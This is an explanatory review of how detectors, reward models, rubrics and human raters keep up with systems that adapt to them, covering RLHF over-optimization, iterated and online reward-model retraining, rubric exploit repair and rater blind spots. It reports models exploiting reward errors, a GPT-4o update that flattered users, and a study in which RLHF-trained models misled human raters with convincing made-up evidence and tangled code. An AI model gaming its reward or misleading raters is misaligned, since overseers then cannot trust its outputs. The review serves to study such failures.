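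The detector was more than 80 percent accurate against adversaries that ignored it, for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy from 91 percent to below 30 percent. Against an adversary that took the detector into account, its accuracy fell close to chance at some of the adversary's settings. The researchers then trained another detector against an adversary that kept adapting to it, and this detector's accuracy stayed above 70 percent at every setting. They had recognized that the two sides might keep adapting to each other without settling, as in the inspection game, but in practice the training stabilized.

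The better detector didn't change during the final test, while the adversary could still adapt to it. It was therefore a static detector designed with the adversary's response in mind, like the well-designed slow detector in the regression example. Its 70 percent result came against the kind of attack it had trained on, and a different attack might do better.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation*, compared a frozen detector with one that kept learning. They simulated two simple games, blackjack and collecting items on a grid, with a cheater who could see information hidden from honest players. After each game, the detector estimated the probability that the player had cheated.

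The cheater learned by reinforcement learning, and its reward was its winnings minus a penalty for looking suspicious. The researchers varied the weight of that penalty from 0.01 to 10. In one version of the experiment only the cheater learned, and in the other the detector learned too.

The frozen detector performed worse overall. At the same level of detection, cheaters also won more against it than against the detector that kept learning. Park and colleagues give exact figures for the grid game at the lowest penalty weight. The scores below are the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen cheater's game as more suspicious than an honest player's, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

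| | Detector before joint training | Detector after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Original cheater | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Cheater after joint training | 0.77 | 0.91 |

At this weight, the cheater had almost no incentive to evade detection. The detector improved mainly because it was trained on more varied cheating, and it also got better at recognizing the original cheater. This part of the benefit has little to do with keeping up with evasion, so an owner could get some of it by collecting more varied examples before freezing the detector.

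When the penalty weight was 1 or more, even the detector that kept learning scored only about 0.5 to 0.6. But evasion reduced cheaters' gains, and at a score of 0.6 they kept roughly 30 to 40 percent of the advantage that unrestrained cheating gave them over honest play. In blackjack, where honest players lost 3 percent of a bet per hand and unrestrained cheaters won 70 percent, careful cheaters would win about 19 to 26 percent. One game may not provide enough evidence to distinguish careful cheating from luck, so Park and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across many games.

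The simulation gave both sides unusually good information. During training, the detector received the true label of every game, which no games company could supply. The cheater saw its exact suspicion score, while a real cheater learns little more than whether their account has been banned.

### How the cases differ from language-model training

The table sets out the main differences between the cases. "Faster side" means the side that changed more quickly during the comparison.

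| Case | Does the producer respond to the detector? | Detector's new information | Faster side | Effect on undetected defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random testing | No | Earlier test results, checked against a correct program | Detector | First failure found with 30–50% fewer tests in most cases |
| Tests for each change at Meta | No | The change and its apparent purpose | Neither | Unknown, but candidate catches about doubled |
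| Android malware, frozen detector | Partly | None | Producer | Missed malware rose from 1.7% to 64.1% |
| Android malware, updated detector | Partly | 50–400 labels a month | Unclear | Much better than frozen with one method, no better with another |
| Malware families | Partly | Labels for every batch | Detector | Not measured, but classification errors fell from 17.5% to 3.3% |
| Altered images | Yes | Attacks generated during training | Producer, in the final test | Accuracy above 70% at every setting, instead of near 50% at some |
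| Game cheating | Yes | True label of every game | Neither | Better than frozen, but close to guessing under strong evasion |

The game simulation is the closest to language-model training because, in both, a training algorithm adjusts the producer according to a detector's score. Malware authors get much less feedback, so a frozen detector that takes years to fail against them could fail against a policy within a single training run, as the weak judge did in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

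The source of the producer's incentive also differs. Malware makes money and cheating wins games whether or not anyone is checking, so the producer's advantage *b* in the threshold model comes from outside the detector. During training, a defect benefits a policy only through its reward. A mistake in the reward signal can therefore create a defect that would otherwise be rare, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, whereas a mistake in an antivirus program lets existing malware through. Correcting the reward signal can remove the incentive for the defect as well as raise the catch rate.

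Developers also control both the policy and the detector. They can stop training the policy while they collect new judgments, or go back to an earlier version if they find a problem. An antivirus company can't make malware authors stop working while it retrains its detector.

Correct labels are the hardest thing to carry over to language-model training. Chen and colleagues had the original programs, Park and colleagues knew who was cheating, and the malware researchers could use the verdicts of many antivirus engines. A developer training a chatbot on open-ended questions often has only another person's or model's opinion of the answer, and that person or model may miss the same errors as the detector being corrected.

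## Is a reward model a static or an adaptive detector?

A reward model is usually a static detector during a training run. Over several runs it can be adaptive, if developers collect new judgments on the latest policy's answers and retrain it. It can therefore count as either, like the spam filter whose owner retrains it once a month.

### Frozen, retrained or continuously updated

In the simplest arrangement, developers train the reward model once, on answers from the starting policy, and then freeze it. In iterated RLHF, they keep it frozen within each round and retrain it between rounds. In online RLHF, they update the reward model and the policy together after every small batch of judgments.

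Retraining the reward model between rounds appears to be common in industry. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the practice as widely adopted, and *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) says the most advanced training has shifted to it. But the examples they cite, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, date from 2023 or earlier. More recently, OpenAI reported that it recognized its flattery and goblin problems only after release, which suggests that corrections can still be slow.

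Even in iterated RLHF, the reward model acts as a static detector for long stretches of the policy's training. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the policy trained for 6,000 steps against each version of the reward model.

### Over-optimizing a frozen reward model

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a policy trains for a long time against a frozen reward model. They used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and then trained policies against the smaller models. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as a gold reward that rises, peaks and then falls. The smaller model's score keeps going up. Researchers call this pattern *over-optimization*.

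Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the decline to a mismatch in the data. The reward model was trained on the starting policy's answers, but as training changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers unlike any in its training data. More judgments of the starting policy's answers can't fully solve this, because a reward model of limited capacity can't be accurate on all answers and will fit the kind it was trained on best.

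### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues used the same kind of simulation to find out whether retraining prevents over-optimization. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of the human raters. Each of four rounds went as follows:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one.
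2. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, starting from the same base model each time.
3. They trained the policy against the reward model.

They usually ran each arrangement eight times, and they compared the reward model's scores with the gold reward on 2,000 instructions kept out of training. They also varied which data, reward model and starting policy they carried over from one round to the next.

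| What to carry over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | Latest round only, a sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling worked best, and the sample was slightly better than the latest round alone |
| Reward model | The newest, the average score of all so far, the lowest score of any so far, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters, but at 160 million the average and lowest scores came close to pooling the judgments |
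| Starting policy | The original, the latest, or a blend | The original was the most reliable |

With pooled judgments and the original starting policy, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward narrowed with each round. The gains shrank each time and mostly leveled off after three rounds. Some over-optimization remained after the fourth round in every arrangement.

The benefit was clearest for policies that had changed a lot from the original. Researchers measure this change by *KL divergence*, which is zero when a policy still writes exactly as the original did and grows as the two become less alike. Above a divergence of about 200, the gold reward of first-round policies collapsed to below zero, while that of fourth-round policies that had started again from the original stayed above zero.

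A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 choices did better than the first reward model, which also had 1,000, so fresh choices are more useful than old ones. Pooling all four rounds gave the reward model 4,000 choices by the last round. The extra choices probably explain most of its lead, because a sample drawn from all four rounds was as varied as the pool but only slightly better than the latest round alone.

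#### Policies that did not recover

Policies that continued from the previous round did worst. They over-optimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had also made their answers less varied, so later training had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Blending the latest policy with its starting point gave steady gains on average, but runs that had over-optimized badly still didn't recover.

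In the threshold model, a better detector may not be enough for such a policy. Suppose retraining raises the catch rate from 10 to 20 percent after 36 rounds, when hidden defects have become as common as good outputs. The ratio of hidden defects to good outputs then takes about 68 more rounds to return to its starting value. If the developers go back to the original policy instead, they restore that ratio immediately and keep the better detector.

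#### A static judge behind the reward model

The gold model in these experiments never changed. Wolf and colleagues had an adaptive reward model, but it adapted to the gold model's ratings, and the gold model also gave the final scores. The narrowing gap shows that the reward models came to agree with the gold model. If the gold model overrated some kind of bad answer, each new reward model would learn to overrate it too, and neither score would reveal the problem. Human raters also have blind spots, which may change from one round to the next.

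### Updating after every batch

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared four ways of using the same number of judgments to train a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, supplied the judgments in place of human raters.

| Method | When the reward model changes | Answers the rater compares |
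|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never, once policy training starts | Two from the starting policy |
| Periodic | Every 25,600 choices | Two from the latest policy |
| Online | Every 64 choices | Two chosen at random from 16 by the latest policy |
| Information-directed | Every 64 choices | The two of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain |

The periodic method pools all choices so far and restarts from the original policy each time, which is close to the arrangement that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. All three methods that revised the reward model did much better than the offline method given the same number of choices.

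The researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model to find uncertain comparisons. Each network predicted which answer the rater would prefer, and the system chose the pair on which these predictions varied most for the rater to compare. One prompt was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would have given the reward model almost no information, so the system chose "positive" and "Neutral" instead.

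The information-directed method used fewer than 20,000 choices to match an offline policy trained on 200,000. This tenfold reduction came from combining continuous updating with better questions. Asghari and colleagues found large benefits from each, but the effect of continuous updating alone is hard to isolate because the online method also differed from the offline one in other ways, such as sampling more answers per prompt and adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Without that constant, online training improved for a while and then collapsed.

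The researchers also project a thousandfold reduction in the number of choices needed, from a billion to a million. They extrapolated this from a curve fitted to their results. They had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection goes far beyond anything they tested.

Asking about uncertain pairs helps only when the uncertainty shows in the reward model's predictions. If all 100 networks overrate the same kind of bad answer, their predictions may agree, and the rater may never see the comparison. Choosing some pairs at random, as with audits, would give raters a chance to find such errors.

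The same simulated rater supplied the choices and scored the final policies. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a policy learns to score well with one unchanging rater, and it can't show how many defects escaped detection.

### When retraining fails to keep up

Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining the reward model can leave a policy far from what people want even when the new judgments are correct. They call this *alignment collapse*. The policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, and the developers retrain the reward model on those answers. By the time retraining has corrected the error, the policy has moved on to answers where the reward model is wrong in some other way.

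As a crude example, suppose answers get better up to 200 words and worse after that, but the reward model can learn only that longer is better or that shorter is. From answers of about 100 words, it learns that longer is better, and the policy moves to 400. If the developers retrain it only on the new answers, it learns that shorter is better, and the policy drops below 200. Each version of the reward model correctly ranks the answers it was trained on, but the policy never settles at 200 words.

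#### The steering term

A policy's answers affect its rewards in two ways. Each answer earns a score now, and once a rater has judged it, it changes how the reward model scores later answers. Ordinary training considers only the current score. Gauthier and colleagues worked out what a far-sighted policy would maximize instead:

effective reward = current score + **g** · **i**

Here **g** is the direction in which moving the reward model's parameters would raise the average score of the policy's answers fastest. The *influence* of an answer, **i**, is how the parameters would move if that answer counted slightly more in the reward model's training. The product **g** · **i** is the *parameter-steering term*. It is positive if giving the answer more weight would raise the average score, and negative if it would lower it.

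An overrated answer tends to have a negative steering term, because the rater's judgment will show that its score was too high. This would push a far-sighted policy away from such answers. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower, because the theory assumes that the reward model reaches its best fit before the policy changes again.

I think the exact term also has a drawback. It favors answers whose use in training would raise the reward model's scores for other answers, whether or not those answers deserve it. The correction that Gauthier and colleagues tested avoids this by considering only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score.

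#### A correction for short-sighted training

They call their method *foresighted policy optimization*, or FPO. For a reward model trained to minimize squared error, it adds this amount to each answer's score:

correction = −γ × (score − true value) × sensitivity²

The constant γ sets the strength of the correction, and sensitivity measures how strongly the answer's score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. If an answer is worth 5 but scores 8, and γ × sensitivity² is 0.5, the correction is −1.5 and the policy receives a reward of 6.5. The correction is positive when an answer scores less than it is worth.

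Nobody knows the true value; if developers did, they could train on it directly. A second version of FPO therefore estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update lowered an answer's score, the reward model was probably overrating that answer and may still be, so FPO penalizes the policy further.

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the version with true values in a simulation. A policy chose ten numbers, and the true value of its choice peaked at one combination. They retrained the reward model, a small neural network, on the latest 50 outputs, five of them new each time. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training approached the peak and then drifted away from it, while FPO converged on it.

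They then trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for 500 steps. At each step the model wrote eight answers to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A different language model compared the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison with ordinary training | FPO preferred | Ordinary training preferred | Ties | FPO's share without ties |
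|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true values | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO with estimated errors | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The larger gain depends on information that ordinary training lacked when selecting answers, so it is partly the benefit of an audit. A developer without true values can get only the smaller gain. The true values also came from an odd source, a frozen copy of the same Llama model, which scored each answer by the probability it assigned to that answer. FPO may have done well on TruthfulQA partly because it kept the policy closer to the original model.

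The researchers trained each version once and compared the trained versions only with one another, so the language-model results don't show that ordinary retraining made the model worse than it was at the start. The evidence for collapse comes from the simulations.

### Why retraining helped in one case and failed in the other

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining steadily improved the reward model, but in the main simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the reward model never caught up with the policy. The two setups differed in several ways.

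| | Wolf and colleagues, best arrangement | Gauthier and colleagues, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments kept | All | Latest 50 |
| Policy at the start of a round | The original | The latest |
| Reward model at the start of a round | The same base model | The latest |
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 |
| Policy steps per round | 6,000 | 15 |

Keeping old judgments seems to matter most. When Gauthier and colleagues repeated their simulation with a reward model that kept training on every output so far, ordinary training came close to the peak. Keeping 500 outputs was not reliably better than keeping one. The large benefit of keeping the full history is consistent with the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where pooling succeeded.

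The reward model's capacity also matters. When Gauthier and colleagues enlarged both of its layers from 32 units to 256, the collapse largely disappeared, even though they still retrained it on only 50 outputs. But small reward models don't always fail. Retraining helped even the smallest ones that Wolf and colleagues used, which had a hundredth as many parameters as the gold model they were imitating.

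It is less clear whether developers need to restart the policy. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies that continued from the previous round failed to recover, but the reward models had learned from only a sample of past judgments. In the simulation with the full history, the policy continued throughout and did well. A useful test would be to take a language model that has already over-optimized and continue training it with a reward model that has learned from all the judgments.

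In simulations by Gauthier and colleagues, every judgment was correct, so retraining fixed errors on the answers it covered. But a small model with a short memory became or stayed wrong about other answers. Gauthier and colleagues describe retraining as reinforcing the errors that the policy exploits. That would be fully true if raters also accepted the answers that exploit those errors, because the reward model would then learn that those answers were good.

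### Retraining without new judgments

Human judgments are expensive, so some researchers revise the reward model without collecting any. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones but give more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy would be likely to write:

weight = (current probability of answer 1 × current probability of answer 2) ÷ (the same product under the starting policy)

If the policy is now three times as likely to write the first answer and twice as likely to write the second, the pair counts six times as much. The reward model then fits best on the kinds of answers the policy writes now, but less well on the kinds it used to write.

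On a summarization task, a simulated rater preferred the resulting summaries to reference summaries 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent after ordinary training. Reweighting probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of about 1.01. They also changed the penalty that limits how far the policy moves, measuring distance from the latest policy instead of the original.

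In a separate set of single runs, ordinary training scored 59.6 percent, and changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5. Retraining the reward model with the new weights brought the score to 68.6 percent after one round and 71.7 after two.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model at every training step using the model's own scores. The reward model predicts the average score for each prompt. Answers that score well above that average become good examples, answers well below it become bad ones, and the model is trained to separate them further. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3 percent. A policy trained with it won 54.2 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, up from 51.7 percent.

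Such training can sharpen a reward model whose judgments are already mostly right, but it can't directly correct an answer that the reward model confidently overrates. The training treats that answer as a good example and raises its score. The reward model updates as often as possible, but it receives no outside information. Reweighting old judgments is similarly limited because it can't teach the reward model about a defect that never appeared in them.

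### Changing the rubric

Developers who score answers with a rubric can revise both the criteria and the judge that applies them. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace a shift from fixed criteria toward ones that change as the model changes.

DR Tulu, a research assistant that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, was trained with an adaptive rubric. During training, a language model compared the policy's recent answers and wrote new criteria for them, including some that penalized newly discovered tricks. The rubric therefore changed in response to what the policy wrote, but it still depended on the language model noticing a trick.

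#### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for exploits before the policy has a chance to find them. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only the name of the city. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks. Their system, RubricArmor, uses language models to find and repair such gaps:

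1. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion despite having a serious defect.
2. A verifier checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
3. A repairer changes the rubric.
4. The system keeps the change if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other criteria still work.

The system repeats this up to seven times and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change. The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a language model picked the better answer 70.1 percent of the time, averaged over nine test sets. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1 percent, while the best competing method reached 74.0 percent.

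It was important that the attacker wrote out the bad answers. Accuracy was 71.7 percent when it only described possible defects and 72.8 percent when it wrote answers without trying to cheat. The repaired rubrics had hardly any more criteria than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria.

The repaired rubrics also produced better policies. In training experiments with three small models, RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. For the smallest model, training with the repaired rubrics raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.6 percent to 24.3 percent, while training with the directly written rubrics raised it to 18.2 percent.

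The rubric is fixed once training starts, so it is a static detector, though its designers expected the policy to respond to it. Its weakness is that a language model has to predict the exploits before training, and the policy may find others over thousands of training steps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also warn that when the judge wrongly reports a defect, the mistake can end up in the rubric.

#### Leaving out criteria at random

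Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang, Guo and colleagues, randomly omits some criteria from the reward at each training step. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The rubric varies, but not in response to the policy's answers, and each criterion has the same chance of omission throughout training. The rubric is therefore a static detector, like the calendar company's random test generator.

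Random omission can still make some exploits harder to learn. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, while another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50 percent chance of omission, both answers keep an average advantage of 2 points. But the first answer's advantage is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The training signal is therefore noisier for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for a broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as a motivation for the method and don't claim to have proven that it explains the results.

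They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the gold reward. Without omission, the gold score in medicine peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table gives gold scores in percent on questions from separate benchmarks.

| Criteria omitted | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
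|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Omitting criteria had little effect on the best score and mainly slowed the decline afterward. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak when no criteria were omitted and still fell 16.4 points when half were. In medicine, omitting 60 percent of the criteria was slightly worse than omitting none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good.

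Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward nearly the same thing. If two such criteria are each omitted independently half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time, so a trick that satisfies both usually still earns reward. Omitting similar criteria together removes that reward half the time, and this improved the gold score further.

In medicine, stopping the ordinary run early would have worked at least as well as omitting half the criteria. The ordinary run peaked at 31.2, while the run with half the criteria omitted averaged 30.1 late in training. But finding that peak requires regular checks with the gold judge, which costs 20 times as much as the training judge.

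## Do human raters learn to catch what they used to miss?

Individual raters can learn to catch what they used to miss if someone promptly tells them which judgments were wrong. But the best evidence for this concerns writing style, and developers mostly need raters to catch factual errors, bad advice and flattery. A group of raters can also improve because a company drops the weak ones, and the company can change its instructions, its tests, or how much weight it gives to ratings. OpenAI dealt with its flattering update to GPT-4o mostly through changes at the company, and the users whose thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the problem didn't have to learn anything.

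### Learning from corrections

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Some participants found out after every pair whether they were right, and the rest got their results only at the end. People with immediate feedback were right 65.1 percent of the time, and the others were right 55.4 percent of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing.

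The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 percent with each pair for people who got feedback, while those who got none did not improve over the 20 pairs. Many participants started with wrong ideas about machine-written text, such as that it would be stiff and hard to read. Several people in the group without feedback got most pairs wrong, probably because they stuck to a mistaken rule. People in that group did worse than chance when they felt most certain.

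Some people seem to learn to spot machine-written text without being corrected. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to sort English articles into human-written and machine-written ones. Four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing flagged 57 percent of the machine-written articles, but also about half of the human-written ones. Five people who often did caught 93 percent and wrongly flagged about 4 percent. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles. This doesn't prove that practice improved their detection, because people with a sharp ear for prose may be more likely to use chatbots for writing.

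Neither experiment tested whether people learn to notice factual errors. Milička and colleagues told GPT-4o that its text need not be factually correct, and Russell and colleagues did not investigate accuracy because their participants seldom relied on it. More than half of the five frequent users' explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as the overuse of "crucial" and "testament". In RLHF, a model has usually written both answers, so recognizing a machine's style doesn't help a rater choose between them.

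One of the five participants shows how a skill can go out of date. This person caught between 87 and 100 percent of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI then released o1-pro, which used more contractions and slang, and the participant took these as signs of a human author. The catch rate fell to 17 percent, and then to zero when the researchers told o1-pro to avoid its usual writing patterns. The other four still caught at least 86 percent in both tests. Nobody had told any of the five which articles they got wrong, so the participant who was failing had no reason to stop relying on those signs.

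### When training makes errors harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how changing the policy affects raters. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to judge the answer with the story in front of them. In the other, the model wrote a short program, and raters had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test inputs.

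The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python well. Each judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice. Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct verdicts. The table shows catch rates calculated from their results for questions that both versions of the model got wrong, with "unsure" counted as a catch.

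| Task and training reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers caught, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 59.0%, 34.9% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 53.3%, 29.8% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 70.4%, 52.1% |

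RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Raters used the full three minutes on stories both before and after RLHF. On programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF, so laziness doesn't explain the increase in approval.

The errors had become harder to find. The original story model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, which exposed the error. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The programs became more tangled, so raters relied more on running their own tests, which were usually simple. In one example, a program written after RLHF passed every test a rater wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent of the full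 set but failed the rater's first test.

In the threshold model, a catch rate of 59 percent stops a defect from spreading if the producer copies it up to 2.4 times as readily as a good output. At 34.9 percent, the limit is only about 1.5 times. A defect that was dying out before training could therefore start to spread afterward, even though the raters were as careful as ever.

#### A dispute about the training setup

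There is good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF would have produced such misleading models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the policy couldn't have answered 86 to 88 percent of the questions from the text it saw. The reward models never saw the stories. When a policy can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognize it, training can teach the policy little except how to sound convincing.

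Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they used the newer model with the cut stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The cuts therefore explain most of the missing improvement, but not all of the original result. The original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and its tight limit on answer length may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming task.

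The original paper's first author defended the missing stories by saying that human judges in an earlier study also lacked the full text. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentions the cuts.

The criticism is mainly about how the misleading outputs arose. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and the raters in that study had the full stories. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore still evidence that careful people catch fewer errors when a policy has learned in training to sound right. The results don't show whether the raters would have learned to catch those errors, because Wen and colleagues did not correct them and then test them on another round of outputs.

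### Raters who do not recognize their own choices

Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal their mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when they are asked to explain a choice they didn't make. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu used the next page to show them the answer they had rejected, tell them they had selected it, and ask why it was better.

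Participants objected to only 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13 percent of swaps at the time.

One participant in Wu's experiment chose an answer explaining that the name "morning star" for Lucifer comes from the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant defended that answer as "specific and accurate".

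The 9 percent figure probably understates how many people suspected something. If we count what participants wrote afterward, 40 percent showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described them at the end though they hadn't objected to any case. Participants also saw only one answer when they wrote their explanation, so many may have forgotten the other or assumed they had clicked the wrong button. Rating platforms don't normally swap answers, and the experiment did not test whether people notice defects.

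It does suggest that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a rater had good reasons for a choice. If a company tells a rater a week later that they chose badly, the rater may learn little unless they can see both answers again, since many of Wu's participants couldn't reliably recognize their choice moments after making it.

### Rare defects

Even a rater who knows what a defect looks like may miss it when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and they have studied it mostly in people who search X-rays for tumors or luggage for weapons. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have raised the share of targets that people miss from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent just by making the targets rarer. The best-known early demonstration is "Rare items often missed in visual searches", by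 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005).

People who experience this effect don't usually become worse at telling targets from other things. They demand more evidence before they report one, and they may also give up searching sooner. Researchers separate ability from willingness with two measures. Write *z* for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Then:

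sensitivity = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

A false alarm here is the rejection of a sound output. A rater with a high criterion rejects little, and a rater with a negative one rejects readily. Suppose a rater has a sensitivity of 1.5 and 20 percent of answers are defective. Changing only the criterion gives these results:

| Criterion | Defects caught | Sound answers rejected | All verdicts that are wrong | Undetected defect rate |
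|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 85% | 33% | 29% | 5.2% |
| 0 | 77% | 23% | 23% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 5% | 15% | 12.8% |

The reluctant rater in the last row misses more than half of the defects but makes the fewest mistakes overall. A company that scored its raters by the share of correct verdicts would therefore encourage this behavior. If misses and false alarms count equally, the criterion that minimizes mistakes is:

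best criterion = ln(sound answers ÷ defective answers) ÷ sensitivity

With 20 percent defective, the best criterion is 0.92. With 2 percent defective, it is 2.6, and the rater catches only about 3 percent of defects. The imaginary producer from the earlier models copies defects 1.2 times as readily as good outputs. If it faces a rater who always uses the best criterion, rare defects spread because the catch rate is below the threshold. They settle at about 7 percent of outputs, compared with 0.8 percent for the learning detector. Rarity alone is enough to protect defects from this rater, who never forgets anything and responds at once to how common they are.

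#### Categories that widen

In 2018, David Levari and colleagues described the opposite effect, which they called *prevalence-induced concept change*. They showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. About half were blue at first. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue. In similar experiments, when threatening faces became rare, people called more neutral faces threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they objected to more of the borderline ones.

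A rater affected in this way would catch more of the rare defects but also reject more good answers. For example, if a policy almost stopped flattering people, the rater might start to treat ordinary politeness as flattery.

Whether people learn to catch what they used to miss seems to depend in large part on whether they get feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked people to pick out abnormal blood cells, which can be a sign of leukemia. Each person judged 360 images with feedback after every one and 360 without. In both sets, half of the first 120 cells were abnormal, and a fifth of the rest were.

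With feedback, both novices and medical professionals became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal as abnormal cells became rarer, although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, both groups changed little or not at all. Lyu and colleagues explain that feedback indirectly reveals how rare the target is. People who mostly answer "no" and keep hearing that they are right conclude that there is little to find. Without feedback, they may wonder whether they are answering "no" too often.

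The novices were right 68.6 percent of the time with feedback and 66.8 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who had feedback first were still reluctant to call cells abnormal in the next set. Half of the cells were now abnormal, but nobody told the novices so, and their criterion stayed at about 0.9 for all 120 images.

Other experiments have replicated the low-prevalence effect more consistently than its opposite. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online study of skin lesions in which low prevalence made people more reluctant to report a target when they had feedback. Without feedback, there was a weak trend in the opposite direction, which could have been due to chance. In a road-hazard experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, withholding feedback removed the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. The reversal seems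 most reliable when the category is vague, as with colors or research ethics.

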